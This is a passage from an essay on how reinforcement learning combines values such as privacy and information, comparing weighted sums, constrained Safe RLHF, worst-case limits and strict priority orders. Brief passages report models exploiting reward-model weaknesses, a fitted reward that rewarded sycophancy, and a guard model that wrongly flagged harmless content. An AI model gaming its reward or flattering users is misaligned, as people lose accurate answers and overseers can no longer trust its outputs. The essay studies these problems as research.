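| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights improved accuracy but did worse than fixed weights on format and length. The fixed weights also had the better equal-weight average, shown in the last column. Yuan and colleagues prefer the adaptive result because they think a math assistant should above all be correct. Few people would disagree, but none of the three factors represents that judgment. The method raised the weight of accuracy because accuracy was lagging, and it would have raised the weight of format instead if format had been the hardest reward to obtain.

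For values such as privacy and information, this means that the exchange rate changes during training without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1 and differ only in the first factor. With the settings that Yuan and colleagues used for math, the weights would develop like this:

| Average information reward | Average privacy reward | Points of information that one point of privacy is worth |
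|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

At the start, a privacy violation lowers a response's reward a great deal. Once the assistant protects privacy well on average, the penalty for the same violation is a sixth as large relative to the reward for information. A developer may welcome this when it directs effort to whatever needs improvement. It makes less sense if the weight was supposed to express how serious a violation is, since revealing someone's address doesn't become less harmful because the assistant has been discreet with other people.

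Lu and Jiang's own method raises a reward's weight while that reward's covariance with the training signal is below a target, and never lowers it. With the highest target they tried, accuracy's share of the total weight grew from a third to 74 percent, and final accuracy rose from 35.8 to 43.5 percent. The developer chooses the target, but the final weight depends on how training goes.

Adaptive weights matter much less when the rewards tend to rise together, as those from ArmoRM's heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence do. Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these three heads, and the average score was 79.5 with adaptive weights and 78.9 with fixed ones. The same heads supplied both the training reward and the test scores.

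Developers can build a stated priority into the method that Yuan and colleagues propose. The researchers tested this by giving accuracy twice the weight of each of the other two rewards. Average accuracy was 45.9 percent when these weights were fixed, 57.4 percent when the method started with them but could change them, and 60.2 percent when they permanently multiplied the method's adaptive weights. The permanent multiplier at least leaves a record of the developer's judgment, although the weights used in training still vary around it.

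## Choosing weights after training, and combining scores without adding them

Fixed weights set the trade-off between values before training, and adaptive weights set it during training. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning often postpone the decision until after training. They keep the reward as a list of scores, train policies that balance the values differently, and let someone choose one of the policies.

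### Keeping the policies that nothing beats

*On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) describes two ways to decide which policies to keep. Both compare policies by their average score on each value. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The Pareto set consists of the Pareto-optimal policies, which are those that no other policy dominates. A coverage set is usually smaller. It contains a best policy for every setting of the weights in a formula, on the assumption that the formula can express what any user wants if its weights are adjusted.

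Finding the Pareto set requires no exchange rate, because dominance compares privacy only with privacy and information only with information. The resulting ranking is incomplete, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the set can become too large to learn or search. A coverage set makes the choice easy because a user's weights identify a policy, but developers must know the form of the formula in advance, and they commonly use a weighted sum. Agents that keep values separate can still be inflexible in other ways. Teoh and colleagues tested eight existing algorithms on games and simulated robots and found that they adapted poorly to changed surroundings.

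### A compromise that no weights select

With equal weights, the sum ranked the public facts last among the three answers to the journalist. Other weights don't put them first either, even though they are Pareto-optimal: the full profile is more informative but less private, and the refusal is more private but less informative. Let w be the weight on information and 1 − w the weight on privacy:

| Response | Information | Privacy | Weighted score | Score at w = 0.5 |
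|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full profile | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | 5.5 |
| B: public facts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: refusal | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9w | 5.5 |

Raising w above 0.5 increases the profile's score and lowering it below 0.5 increases the refusal's, so one of them always scores at least 5.5. The public facts never come first because they score 5 whatever the weights. They could come first under some weights only if their privacy score were above 6.

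In RLHF the public facts don't disappear, because the penalty for leaving the starting model spreads probability over several responses. Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equally often and the penalty strength β is 1. The trained assistant then gives them in these proportions:

| Weight on information | Full profile | Public facts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 17% | 71% |
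| 50% | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| 60% | 71% | 17% | 12% |

The public facts appear at most 23 percent of the time under any weighting, and even with equal weights the full profile appears 38 percent of the time. With β at 0.1 and equal weights, the public facts appear only about 0.3 percent of the time. A starting model that already favors the public facts can keep their share high. If it gives them 80 percent of the time and each of the other responses 10 percent, they still appear about 71 percent of the time with β at 1.

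This protection depends on a penalty for departing from the starting model. Lu and Jiang analyze training as a series of steps, each penalizing only departures from the current policy. The odds between two responses then shift by the same factor at every step, for as long as training continues. At equal weights, ten steps of size 1 also leave the public facts with about 0.3 percent.

### Scoring a response by its weaker value

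The problem comes from adding the scores directly, not from using a single number. If the reward for a response is the lower of its two scores, the profile and the refusal each get 1, and the public facts get the highest reward, 5. This is still a scalar reward, so standard RLHF can train on it. Less drastic rules also work. For example, adding the square roots of the scores gives the public facts 4.5 and the other two 4.2 each, because an extra point raises the total more when it is added to a low score.

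In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favor gradual rules of this kind for safety reasons. In their formula, gains bring diminishing returns and losses count exponentially more as they grow, so a large gain on one value rarely makes up for a serious loss on another. They report that an agent with such a formula solved a toy problem called BreakableBottles faster than one that had to reach a set level of safety before it could pursue performance. They also warn that an agent with many values and a cautious formula might never act, and suggest that when it gets stuck may be a good time to ask a person.

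Taking the lower score requires more of the scales than adding does, because it treats a 5 for privacy as equal to a 5 for information. Adding 5 points to every privacy score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the responses, but it changes the lower-score rule's choice to the full profile, whose lower score is now 6, against 5 for the public facts and 1 for the refusal. The rule therefore needs comparable zero points as well as comparable units. Smith and colleagues list both as open problems and say that some relative scale between objectives is unavoidable. Anyone who rejects the weighted sum because privacy and information share no scale has even more reason to reject this rule.

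Focusing on the weakest value also doesn't guarantee balanced training. Lu and Jiang tested smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on whichever reward is furthest below its ideal. In a single run on one of the Qwen2.5 models, it finished at 44 percent accuracy, slightly ahead of their own method. But its accuracy had dropped at least 10 points from its peak, and its answers were three to four times as long.

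A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether keeping a list of scores is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward, since an agent could directly maximize any single number computed from the list. The commenter still saw advantages in the list, because people can inspect it and change the combining function while the system runs. Smith replied that in their own work the agent learns about each objective separately and combines them only when it picks an action. People can therefore change the function without retraining the agent, but the function still sets an exchange rate between two values wherever it varies smoothly with both.

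### Scoring before or after averaging

With any rule other than a weighted sum, it matters whether developers apply the rule to each response or to the averages. Compare an assistant that always gives the public facts with one that answers half of all requests with the full profile and refuses the other half:

| Order | Always public facts | Half profiles, half refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower score of each response, then average | 5 | 1 |
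| Average each value, then take the lower average | 5 | 5.5 |

Averaging first makes the mixed assistant look better, because it averages 5.5 on both values. But it publishes the home addresses of half the people journalists ask about, and its refusals in other cases don't protect those people. Teoh and colleagues use "scalarized expected return" for averaging before applying the rule, and "expected scalarized return" for applying the rule before averaging. They note that the best policy generally differs between the two when the rule isn't linear.

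Defining the Pareto set by average scores already allows one person's privacy to make up for another's exposure. The public facts are a Pareto-optimal response, but always giving them is not a Pareto-optimal policy, because the mixed assistant scores higher on both averages. The only Pareto-optimal policies are those that give only profiles and refusals, in any proportion. These all tie at equal weights, so the weighted sum does not exclude any policy that is optimal by averages. An editor who prefers the public facts rejects the tradeoff between people, and a search based on averages will not find the policy she wants.

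Standard RLHF scores each response and then averages the scores, so a developer who builds the lower-score rule into the reward gets the order that protects individuals. Averaging first suits quantities that add up across responses, such as computing time. Equal treatment fits neither order well, because it depends on how the assistant's responses to different groups compare.

The same choice comes up within a conversation. Suppose the assistant sends the full profile in one message and refuses a similar request in the next. Its totals are 11 for information and 11 for privacy, compared with 10 and 10 for giving the public facts twice. If the rule instead scores each message separately and adds the results, the profile and the refusal earn 2, while the two sets of public facts earn 10. Smith and colleagues discuss this choice for agents in general. They describe scoring each step as more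 risk-averse, since bad moments can't average out over time, but say the agent learns more slowly.

### Blending trained models

Training a separate model for every weighting is expensive. With three values and weights in steps of 10 percent, there are 66 combinations. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper method:

1. Start from one model and train a separate copy on each reward.
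2. Average the copies' internal parameters, number by number, in some chosen proportion.
3. Try several proportions on sample requests and keep the blend that best suits the user.

Only the first step involves training, so three rewards take three runs instead of 66. Rame and colleagues found that averaging two neural networks works when both start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. It doesn't work for networks trained from scratch.

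Rame and colleagues tested blended language models on summarizing texts, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy, and compared them with models they had trained for particular weightings. They measured the area between the trade-offs each method achieved and an ideal point, so lower is better. The blends scored close to the trained models, with 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. Many of the other text experiments involved little conflict, since the reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate. Finding objects in images was a harder test, because training on small objects made the model worse at large ones. There, an equal blend of models for small, medium and large objects only matched the model they had started from.

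Rame and colleagues count a blend as successful if it scores at least as well on each reward as the corresponding average of the separate copies' scores. This is a poor test of compromise. An equal blend of a model that always publishes the profile and a model that always refuses must score at least 5.5 on each value. An assistant that chooses between publishing and refusing by coin toss would pass, while one that always gives the public facts would fail. Rame and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory covers only users whose preferences are weighted sums of the training rewards, and that such sums can't capture every kind of preference.

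### Putting the weights in the prompt

Newer methods train one model to follow weights given as input. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this controllability and contrasts it with standard RLHF, which trains for a single average preference that the developer chose. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) presents MAESTRO, a method that writes the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, MAESTRO rewards each response with the matching weighted sum of its scores.

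*MATO* (2026) compared methods that train a model for particular weightings with methods that only mention the weights in the prompt. The training methods produced a smooth and evenly spread range of trade-offs, while prompts alone gave poor control, possibly because a model can't easily infer the relative importance of several preferences from one prompt. But the training methods scored lower overall and were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving meaningful answers. *MATO* proposes handling each preference separately and combining the model's next-word predictions in the requested proportions as it writes. This gave better control than prompts alone.

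A smooth range of settings doesn't ensure that the middle ones give sensible results. Someone who asks the journalist's assistant to be 50 percent informative and 50 percent private probably expects something like the public facts, but training on the equally weighted sum of the two scores favors the profile and the refusal instead.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's behavior follows the weights when a reward has many parts. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them. They had each of three smaller models rank responses with the constitution as a guide, then fitted that model's starting weights to its rankings. To try a new weighting, they fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring draft for each prompt.

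More weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful and more harmful. Some trade-off was likely, because Gaebler and colleagues had chosen requests for which the more helpful answer was less safe. The pattern also held for kinds of harmful request that they had left out of training. A separate weight shifted the models' political lean with little effect on harmfulness. The two weights interacted somewhat, since more weight on helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal.

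These results are good evidence that weights can steer behavior predictably when the drafts are fixed. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen in reinforcement learning, where a model writes new drafts as it learns and may exploit the criteria.

### Who sets the exchange rate

Choosing weights after training still puts different values on one scale. An instruction to be 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful makes one point of harmlessness worth four points of helpfulness. The percentages also have no definite meaning until someone fixes the size of a point. If a developer doubles every harmlessness score, the same instruction makes one original point of harmlessness worth eight points of helpfulness.

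The advantage is that people can see the rate and change it. For one of the three models, the weights Gaebler and colleagues fitted rewarded sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own criterion, they could spot the error and replace the reward with a penalty. After retraining, users' stated opinions had much less influence on how the models rated poems and mathematical solutions. Gaebler and colleagues add that a readable reward does not determine which priorities a model should have.

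*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) points out that some Kantian theories hold that treating persons as having a price violates their dignity, even where pricing is possible. Publishing the weights does not answer that objection, because the weights still set a price.

Openness also helps most when the people harmed by a trade-off can see the weights. A journalist who moves the weight toward information gets the information, but the person being profiled loses privacy and never sees the setting. Rame and colleagues support "personalization within bounds", and suggest that models trained on diverse and carefully inspected rewards might set the bounds. Reversibility is also limited, because new weights affect only later answers and can't take back a published address.

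A person can also choose from a set of policies without using weights. An editor who reads samples from several assistants and picks the one that gives public facts has stated no exchange rate between values, and no weighted sum would have led to her choice. This version of the proposal comes closest to avoiding commensuration. It works only if the developer has kept that assistant in the set, and a developer who compared only averages would have dropped it. The editor's choice also settles trade-offs in many kinds of requests that she never looked at.

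### Looking for an answer that wins on every value

Sometimes a closer look at the options removes the need to weigh them. Suppose the assistant hesitates between two drafts for the journalist. One gives the person's job and a way to reach them, and the other gives only the job. Neither draft is better on both values. But "a way to reach them" could mean the employer's press office or a private phone number:

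| Draft | Information | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Job and some way to reach the person | 6 | 4 |
| Job and press office | 7 | 7 |
| Job and private number | 5 | 1 |
| Job only | 4 | 6 |

The scores of 6 and 4 were averages of the two versions. Once the assistant separates them, the press-office draft beats the others on both values. It could protect privacy better than giving the job alone, because a journalist with no official contact might go looking for a home address. The press-office draft would now win under any positive weights, so nobody has to choose them.

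London and Mohseni prove that such an option turns up with positive probability under two conditions. First, the agent's current score for an option on each value must equal the average score it expects after reflection, so it can't assume that reflection will improve everything. Second, the outcomes it considers possible must include a range in which one of the refined options beats all the alternatives on both values.

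The theorem depends almost entirely on its second condition, that a dominating option might turn up. It concludes only that the probability of this is above zero, which could mean one in a million. London and Mohseni call the condition mild because, they argue, it fails only for an agent that is certain no such option exists. Sometimes that certainty is reasonable. To settle the choice between the full profile and the refusal, an answer would have to be as private as the refusal and as informative as the profile, but the home address is part of what makes the profile informative. London and Mohseni accept that refinement may add options without resolving the dilemma. The theorem also leaves out the effort that reflection takes. For a single value, they show that an agent facing diminishing returns should keep refining only while the expected gain justifies the effort.

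An assistant could apply the idea by writing more drafts and discarding any that another draft beats on every value, before anyone applies weights. Changing the units or zero points of the scores would not affect this step, because it compares drafts on one value at a time. It requires a separate score for each value, since a draft can have a higher total but a lower score on one value.

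## Setting limits with constrained reinforcement learning

When no draft scores best on every value, a developer can set a minimum for one value and train the assistant to do as well as it can on another. She then has to decide how much harm to tolerate, but not how much information a point of privacy is worth.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

Researchers usually state this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves from one situation to the next, where the current situation and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what follows. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. The constrained version adds one or more costs and puts a limit on the average of each. For an assistant that answers a single request, the situation is the request and the action is the response, so the problem is to

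maximize average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ d

where d is the limit. Training algorithms need a single number to maximize, so the standard solution replaces the limit with a penalty. Each response earns

helpfulness − λ × (harm − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between improving the assistant and adjusting λ, which rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. At any one step, then, the assistant still trains on a weighted sum. *BeaverTails* (2023), an early application to language models, describes λ as the coefficient that "controls the weighting of cost in the training objective".

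### Safe RLHF

The best-known version of the method comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. It has four steps:

1. Annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and privacy violation.
2. They compare pairs of responses to the same request, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
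3. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward while λ pushes the average cost toward the limit.

A limit on the cost needs a reference point to have a clear meaning. The safety labels provide one by giving the cost a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't do. In the cost model, the probability that a response is harmful is 1 / (1 + e^(−cost)), so a cost of 0 corresponds to 50 percent and a cost of −3 to about 5 percent.

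Annotators also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, with 69.0 percent agreement on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. More than 5 percent of responses can be harmful even when the average is −3. If a tenth of the responses had a cost of 6, which makes them almost certainly harmful, and the rest had a cost of −4, the average would be −3.

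They adjusted λ with the rule

ln λ (new) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed. With the first round's α of 0.01 and a λ of 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ by about 2 percent in one step.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.1 percent for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 percent, according to human annotators. Human judges also rated the final model much more helpful. The limit doesn't account for all of the improvement, because before the second and third rounds the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers from the previous model.

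For a more direct test, they trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one value but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ, with GPT-4 as the judge. But they tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

### The exchange rate behind a limit

Suppose a developer requires the journalist's assistant to average at least 4 for privacy. These are some of the policies it could learn:

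| Policy | Average information | Average privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the full profile | 10 | 1 |
| Always the public facts | 5 | 5 |
| Always the refusal | 1 | 10 |
| Profile 25%, public facts 75% | 6.25 | 4 |
| Profile two thirds, refusal one third | 7 | 4 |

The last policy is the most informative one that meets the limit. If the developer raises the limit to 5, the share of profiles must fall to five ninths, and average information drops to 6. Requiring one more point of privacy therefore lowers average information by one point, and this rate is the multiplier λ. With λ at 1, the profile and the refusal earn the same reward. If λ were slightly lower, the assistant would always publish the profile, and if it were slightly higher, the assistant would always refuse.

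The limit sets the price together with the responses available. Add the press-office draft, which scored 7 on both values:

| Required average privacy | Best policy | Average information | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Half profiles, half press-office drafts | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | Two thirds press-office drafts, one third refusals | 5 | 2 |

A point of privacy is worth four times as much information under the higher limit as under the lower one. The developer chose neither rate and may not know either unless she looks up λ after training.

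Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose at random, whereas a scalar reward always has a best policy that doesn't. In the journalist's case, if the assistant must give the same response every time, the best it can do within the limit of 4 is to give the public facts. The more informative mixture is possible only if the assistant may respond differently to identical requests. The usual penalty for leaving the starting model makes the result less extreme but doesn't change it much. If that model gives the three original responses equally often and β is 1, the trained assistant publishes the profile 58 percent of the time, gives the public facts 15 percent of the time and refuses 27 percent of the time.

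Limiting the average is the wrong way to protect a right. The mixture satisfies the privacy requirement because refusals raise the average, even though two thirds of the responses expose someone's home address.

Harmless requests can also hide the problem by raising the average score. Suppose half of all requests concern algebra, where every answer scores 10 for privacy. An assistant that gives every journalist the full profile now averages 5.5, well above the limit, so λ falls to zero and privacy no longer counts in training. Shakerinava and colleagues also describe how the best constrained policy can depend on how often each starting situation occurs, as it does here. A developer can avoid this problem by applying the limit only to requests about people.

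Pooling different harms creates a similar loophole. Safe RLHF has one cost for all 14 categories, so a model can offset more privacy violations with less hate speech. One of the categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so the same cost can penalize political discussion, which human rights law protects. Mathematically, each value could have its own cost, limit and multiplier, and Dai and colleagues plan to add more categories of preference.

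Several limits may be impossible to meet together. With the three original responses, average information and average privacy never add up to more than 11, so no policy can average 6 on both.

### Controlling the multiplier

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Their data set labels the severity of a harm as minor, moderate or severe. They found that the ordinary updates of λ could make the model collapse, so they capped λ. In training, λ quickly reached the cap, stayed there until the model became safer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero.

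The cap made training more stable but weakened the limit. In the journalist's case, a cap of 0.9 would always make the full profile the best response, leaving average privacy at 1 however long training continued. The cap sets the maximum weight training can give to privacy, so the limit holds only if a lower weight is enough to meet it.

Ji and colleagues report that their method improved safety by 34.2 percent and helpfulness by 34.3 percent, as judged by GPT-4o. When they fixed λ, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. On their own test set, one model trained with the limit beat its starting version in 57.9 percent of safety comparisons and 77.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons. Training the same model on safety alone raised its safety win rate to 95.7 percent. Constrained training doesn't reward a model for becoming safer than the limit requires,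 so a developer who wants more safety has to tighten the limit.

Neither method comes with a proof that training will reach the limit. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for two algorithms that use human judgments directly, without a reward or cost model. They assume that some policy beats the limit by a definite margin. The correct λ is then at most the helpfulness lost by switching to that policy, divided by the margin. Refusing every journalist loses 6 points of information compared with the best mixture and beats the privacy limit by 6, so λ is at most 1, and here it is exactly 1.

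Their guarantee covers the average over all training steps. It could hold even if the assistant published every profile at two thirds of the steps and refused everything at the rest. At any single step, the assistant would then either break the limit or be needlessly unhelpful. The faster algorithm also needs human comparisons for every combination of situation and action at every step. Liu, Kline and Wei tested both algorithms in a simulation with 10 situations, 4 actions and simulated human feedback, and left tests on language models to future work.

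*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different uncertainty, the chance that the finished model breaks its limit. A developer might ask for 95 percent confidence that average harm is low enough. The procedure then has up to a 5 percent chance of approving a model that fails the requirement. The confidence level does not determine how many responses may be harmful. If the limit were a violation rate of 1 percent, about 300 randomly chosen responses without a violation would give 95 percent confidence that the model meets it.

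### Limiting individual responses and worst cases

A developer can protect individuals better by limiting something other than the average score. With the three original responses, four kinds of limit lead to these policies:

| Limit on privacy | Best policy | Average information | Profiles per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 4 | Profile two thirds, refusal one third | 7.00 | 6,667 |
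| Below 4 in at most 1% of responses | Profile 1%, public facts 99% | 5.05 | 100 |
| Worst 5% of responses average at least 4 | Profile 1.25%, public facts 98.75% | 5.06 | 125 |
| At least 4 in every response | Always the public facts | 5.00 | 0 |

Only the last rule protects everyone, and it costs 2 points of average information compared with the first.

The easiest limit to add to Safe RLHF is on the probability of a violation. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the violation rate, so the same algorithm applies. In the table, the multiplier becomes 5, because publishing a profile instead of the public facts gains 5 points of information. This rule treats all violations alike, so revealing a phone number counts as much as revealing a home address.

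A limit on the worst cases takes severity into account. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditional value-at-risk, which is the average score of the worst fraction of responses to a prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues added this measure to the RLHF objective in 2024. If the phone number scored 3 for privacy and the address 1, the rule in the table would let the assistant reveal phone numbers in 2.5 percent of responses, twice the share it allows for addresses.

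Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of harm. They note that an average can miss rare catastrophes, so they in effect require the trained model to exceed any given level of harm no more often than a reference model does. An assistant that publishes profiles two thirds of the time would fail against a reference that always gives the public facts. But if the reference published profiles one time in ten, the new model could too, so the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of limit does in other methods.

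These stricter limits make training harder because serious violations are rare. If 1 percent of responses violate privacy, a group of eight drafts contains a violation only about 8 percent of the time, so the algorithm learns nothing about avoiding violations from most groups. An estimate of the average of the worst 5 percent uses the scores of only 5 of every 100 sampled responses. If a limit applies to every response, no amount of sampling can show that the next one will comply.

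Checking responses as they are generated can come closer to applying a limit to every response. Ji and colleagues trained a separate guard model that rejects unsafe answers and has the assistant try again. Five rounds of filtering improved safety by 40.9 percent on average, but the guard missed 13 percent of harmful content and wrongly flagged 20 percent of harmless content. Dai and colleagues' cost model also made errors, classifying about 86 percent of responses correctly in the last round. Because of such errors, real harm can get through even when the limit on measured harm is zero.

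*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward and cost while the language model generates text, rather than during training, so the model doesn't need to be retrained. The limit still depends on how accurately the cost model detects harm.

Limits on averages are still useful for protecting some rights, such as equal treatment. A developer could require average privacy scores for two ethnic groups to differ by no more than 0.1. Limits on single responses cannot express this requirement, but the developer would still need one, because an assistant that exposed both groups' private information equally often would also meet the requirement.

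### Choosing the limit

The best argument for constraints is that people can understand and check them. A regulator can test a claim that the assistant reveals a home address in at most one response in 10,000, but she learns little about what it will do from a privacy weight of 2. The limit also stays the same during training, whereas the adaptive weights that Yuan and colleagues used can drift. λ changes too, but always in the direction that brings the assistant back to the limit.

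A limit also doesn't require a common unit for privacy and information. If the developer doubles all privacy scores and the limit, the best policy stays the same because λ halves. With a fixed weight, doubling the privacy scores could change the best policy.

Someone still has to choose the limit, and that choice is a decision about values. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls the limit in Safe RLHF "a predefined safety threshold", and Dai and colleagues list it among their technical settings, next to the learning rates. But lowering the journalist's average limit from 4 to 3 raises average information from 7 to 8 and exposes 1,000 more people in every 9,000 requests. Whoever chooses the limit is trading privacy against information, even if they don't compare those outcomes first.

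This objection is strongest against limits on averages, where every change in the limit changes the mixture. A limit on each response can be less precise. Any minimum above 1 and no higher than 5 selects the public facts, so people who disagree about the exact number could still agree on the result. An editor could also set a limit without scores, by deciding that the assistant must never give out a private person's home address. She would still be ranking privacy above the extra information, but she wouldn't have to say how much of one is worth how much of the other.

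The problem with such a rule is that it applies to cases she hasn't considered. A journalist may need an address to investigate a landlord who runs an illegal business from home. Privacy is a qualified right, so the law might permit disclosure in this case after weighing the circumstances, but a limit fixed in advance would prevent it.

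## Ranking values in strict priority

To set a limit, the developer has to say how much privacy is enough. She could avoid choosing a number by ranking privacy above information, so that information matters only when choosing between options that protect privacy equally well. Lexicographic reinforcement learning trains a policy on such a ranking.

### The algorithm and its history

In its plainest form, the method has three steps:

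1. Find the highest average score that any policy can reach on the first value.
2. Keep only the policies that reach it.
3. Among those, find the policy with the highest average score on the second value, and continue in the same way down the list.

No step compares an amount of privacy with an amount of information. If the developer doubles every privacy score or adds 5 points to each, the result stays the same.

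Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) presented an early version in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They had a modest use in mind, which was to choose among several optimal solutions by a further criterion. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) loosened the strict order in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Their planning method can give up a little of the first value, an allowance they call slack, to improve the second. They tested it on a partly self-driving car.

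In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to current learning methods. They present one family of algorithms that estimates how good each action is and another that adjusts the policy directly, as PPO and GRPO do, and prove that both arrive at policies that are optimal in the strict order. They note that Gábor's algorithm is a special case of one of theirs.

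### Why privacy first means refusal

In the journalist's case, ranking privacy first makes the assistant refuse every time. The refusal scores 10 for privacy, the press-office draft 7, the public facts 5 and the full profile 1, so the information scores are never used. The draft is rejected even though it also scores 7 for information. Ranking information first always selects the full profile, so neither order gives the editor the public facts.

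If two refusals protect privacy equally, the one that explains how to seek comment should beat the plain one because it gives more information. But a reward head produces decimals, so exact ties hardly ever occur. If the privacy head gives the plain refusal 9.81 and the more helpful one 9.80, the plain refusal wins, although the difference is probably noise.

The same problem arises when comparing whole policies. Suppose one policy reveals private details in 1.0 percent of its responses and another in 0.9 percent. Strict priority selects the second, however uninformative its responses are. The developer would need to check about 75,000 responses from each policy for a difference that small to exceed two standard errors.

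### A reward with two parts

Strict priority is more plausible when the first value concerns a single catastrophe. Shakerinava and colleagues build on their Safety First condition, which rules out even a small risk of the unsafe outcome. They combine it with completeness, transitivity and independence, and require continuity only among safe outcomes. Hausner's theorem leaves open how many levels of priority a person has, but under these conditions two are enough:

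| Outcome | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | Usefulness of the outcome |
| Unsafe | −1 | 0 |

The average of the reward's first part is the probability of staying safe, minus 1. An agent with this reward first compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and considers usefulness only if they tie on that probability.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to a series of events, on the assumption that past events don't change a person's preferences about the future. If p is the probability that the rest of the series stays safe, the second part is

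usefulness of the series = p × r(e) + γ(e) × usefulness of the rest

where r(e) is the reward for the first event and γ(e) is the factor that scales what follows. Suppose a helpful message earns 5 points and the rest of the conversation has a 10 percent chance of exposing someone's address. The message then counts for 4.5 points.

In this model an unsafe event ends the series, so nothing afterwards affects its value. That assumption fits a fatal crash better than a leak of personal information. Once the assistant has revealed someone's address, the reward gives it no reason to withhold their phone number.

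If later rewards count for less than earlier ones in a finite problem, some policy under such a reward is best from every starting situation and never needs to choose at random. Constrained training can lose both properties. Under a limit on average privacy exposure, the assistant mixed profiles and refusals, and harmless algebra questions could allow more profiles. Under strict priority, it can give the same answer to identical requests, and a safe answer to one request doesn't allow exposure in another. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms, because strict priority breaks only continuity, while a limit on an average also breaks independence.

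They illustrate the rule with an agent that makes four moves on a small map. From one square, it turns away from a large reward because the other direction is safer, but from another, where both directions are equally risky, it heads for the reward. They also compare strict priority with a penalty and a limit in a problem where the shortest route to a target crosses a danger zone. The penalty and a limit that tolerates some risk both lead to a route through the zone, while strict priority and a limit of zero lead to a route around it.

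Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only goals that people can't trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the developer knows the environment and it doesn't change. In the journalist example, giving privacy twice the weight of information yields totals of 21 for the refusal, 15 for the public facts and 12 for the profile, the same order that strict priority produces. The two rules can disagree once the assistant writes new drafts or faces uncertain outcomes.

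### Thresholds and slack

A developer can stop the refusals by counting privacy only up to a threshold. With a threshold of 4, the public facts and the refusal both count as 4 on privacy, and the profile counts as 1. The public facts then rank above the refusal because they score higher on information.

Slack works differently. Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe it as accepting slightly less than the best value on a higher priority so that a lower one can improve. In the journalist's case the allowance can't be slight, because the public facts score 5 points less for privacy than the refusal does:

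| Rule | Left after the first value | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, then information | Refusal | Refusal |
| Information, then privacy | Full profile | Full profile |
| Privacy up to 4, then information | Public facts, refusal | Public facts |
| Privacy within 5 points of the best, then information | Public facts, refusal | Public facts |
| Privacy within 2 points of the best, then information | Refusal | Refusal |

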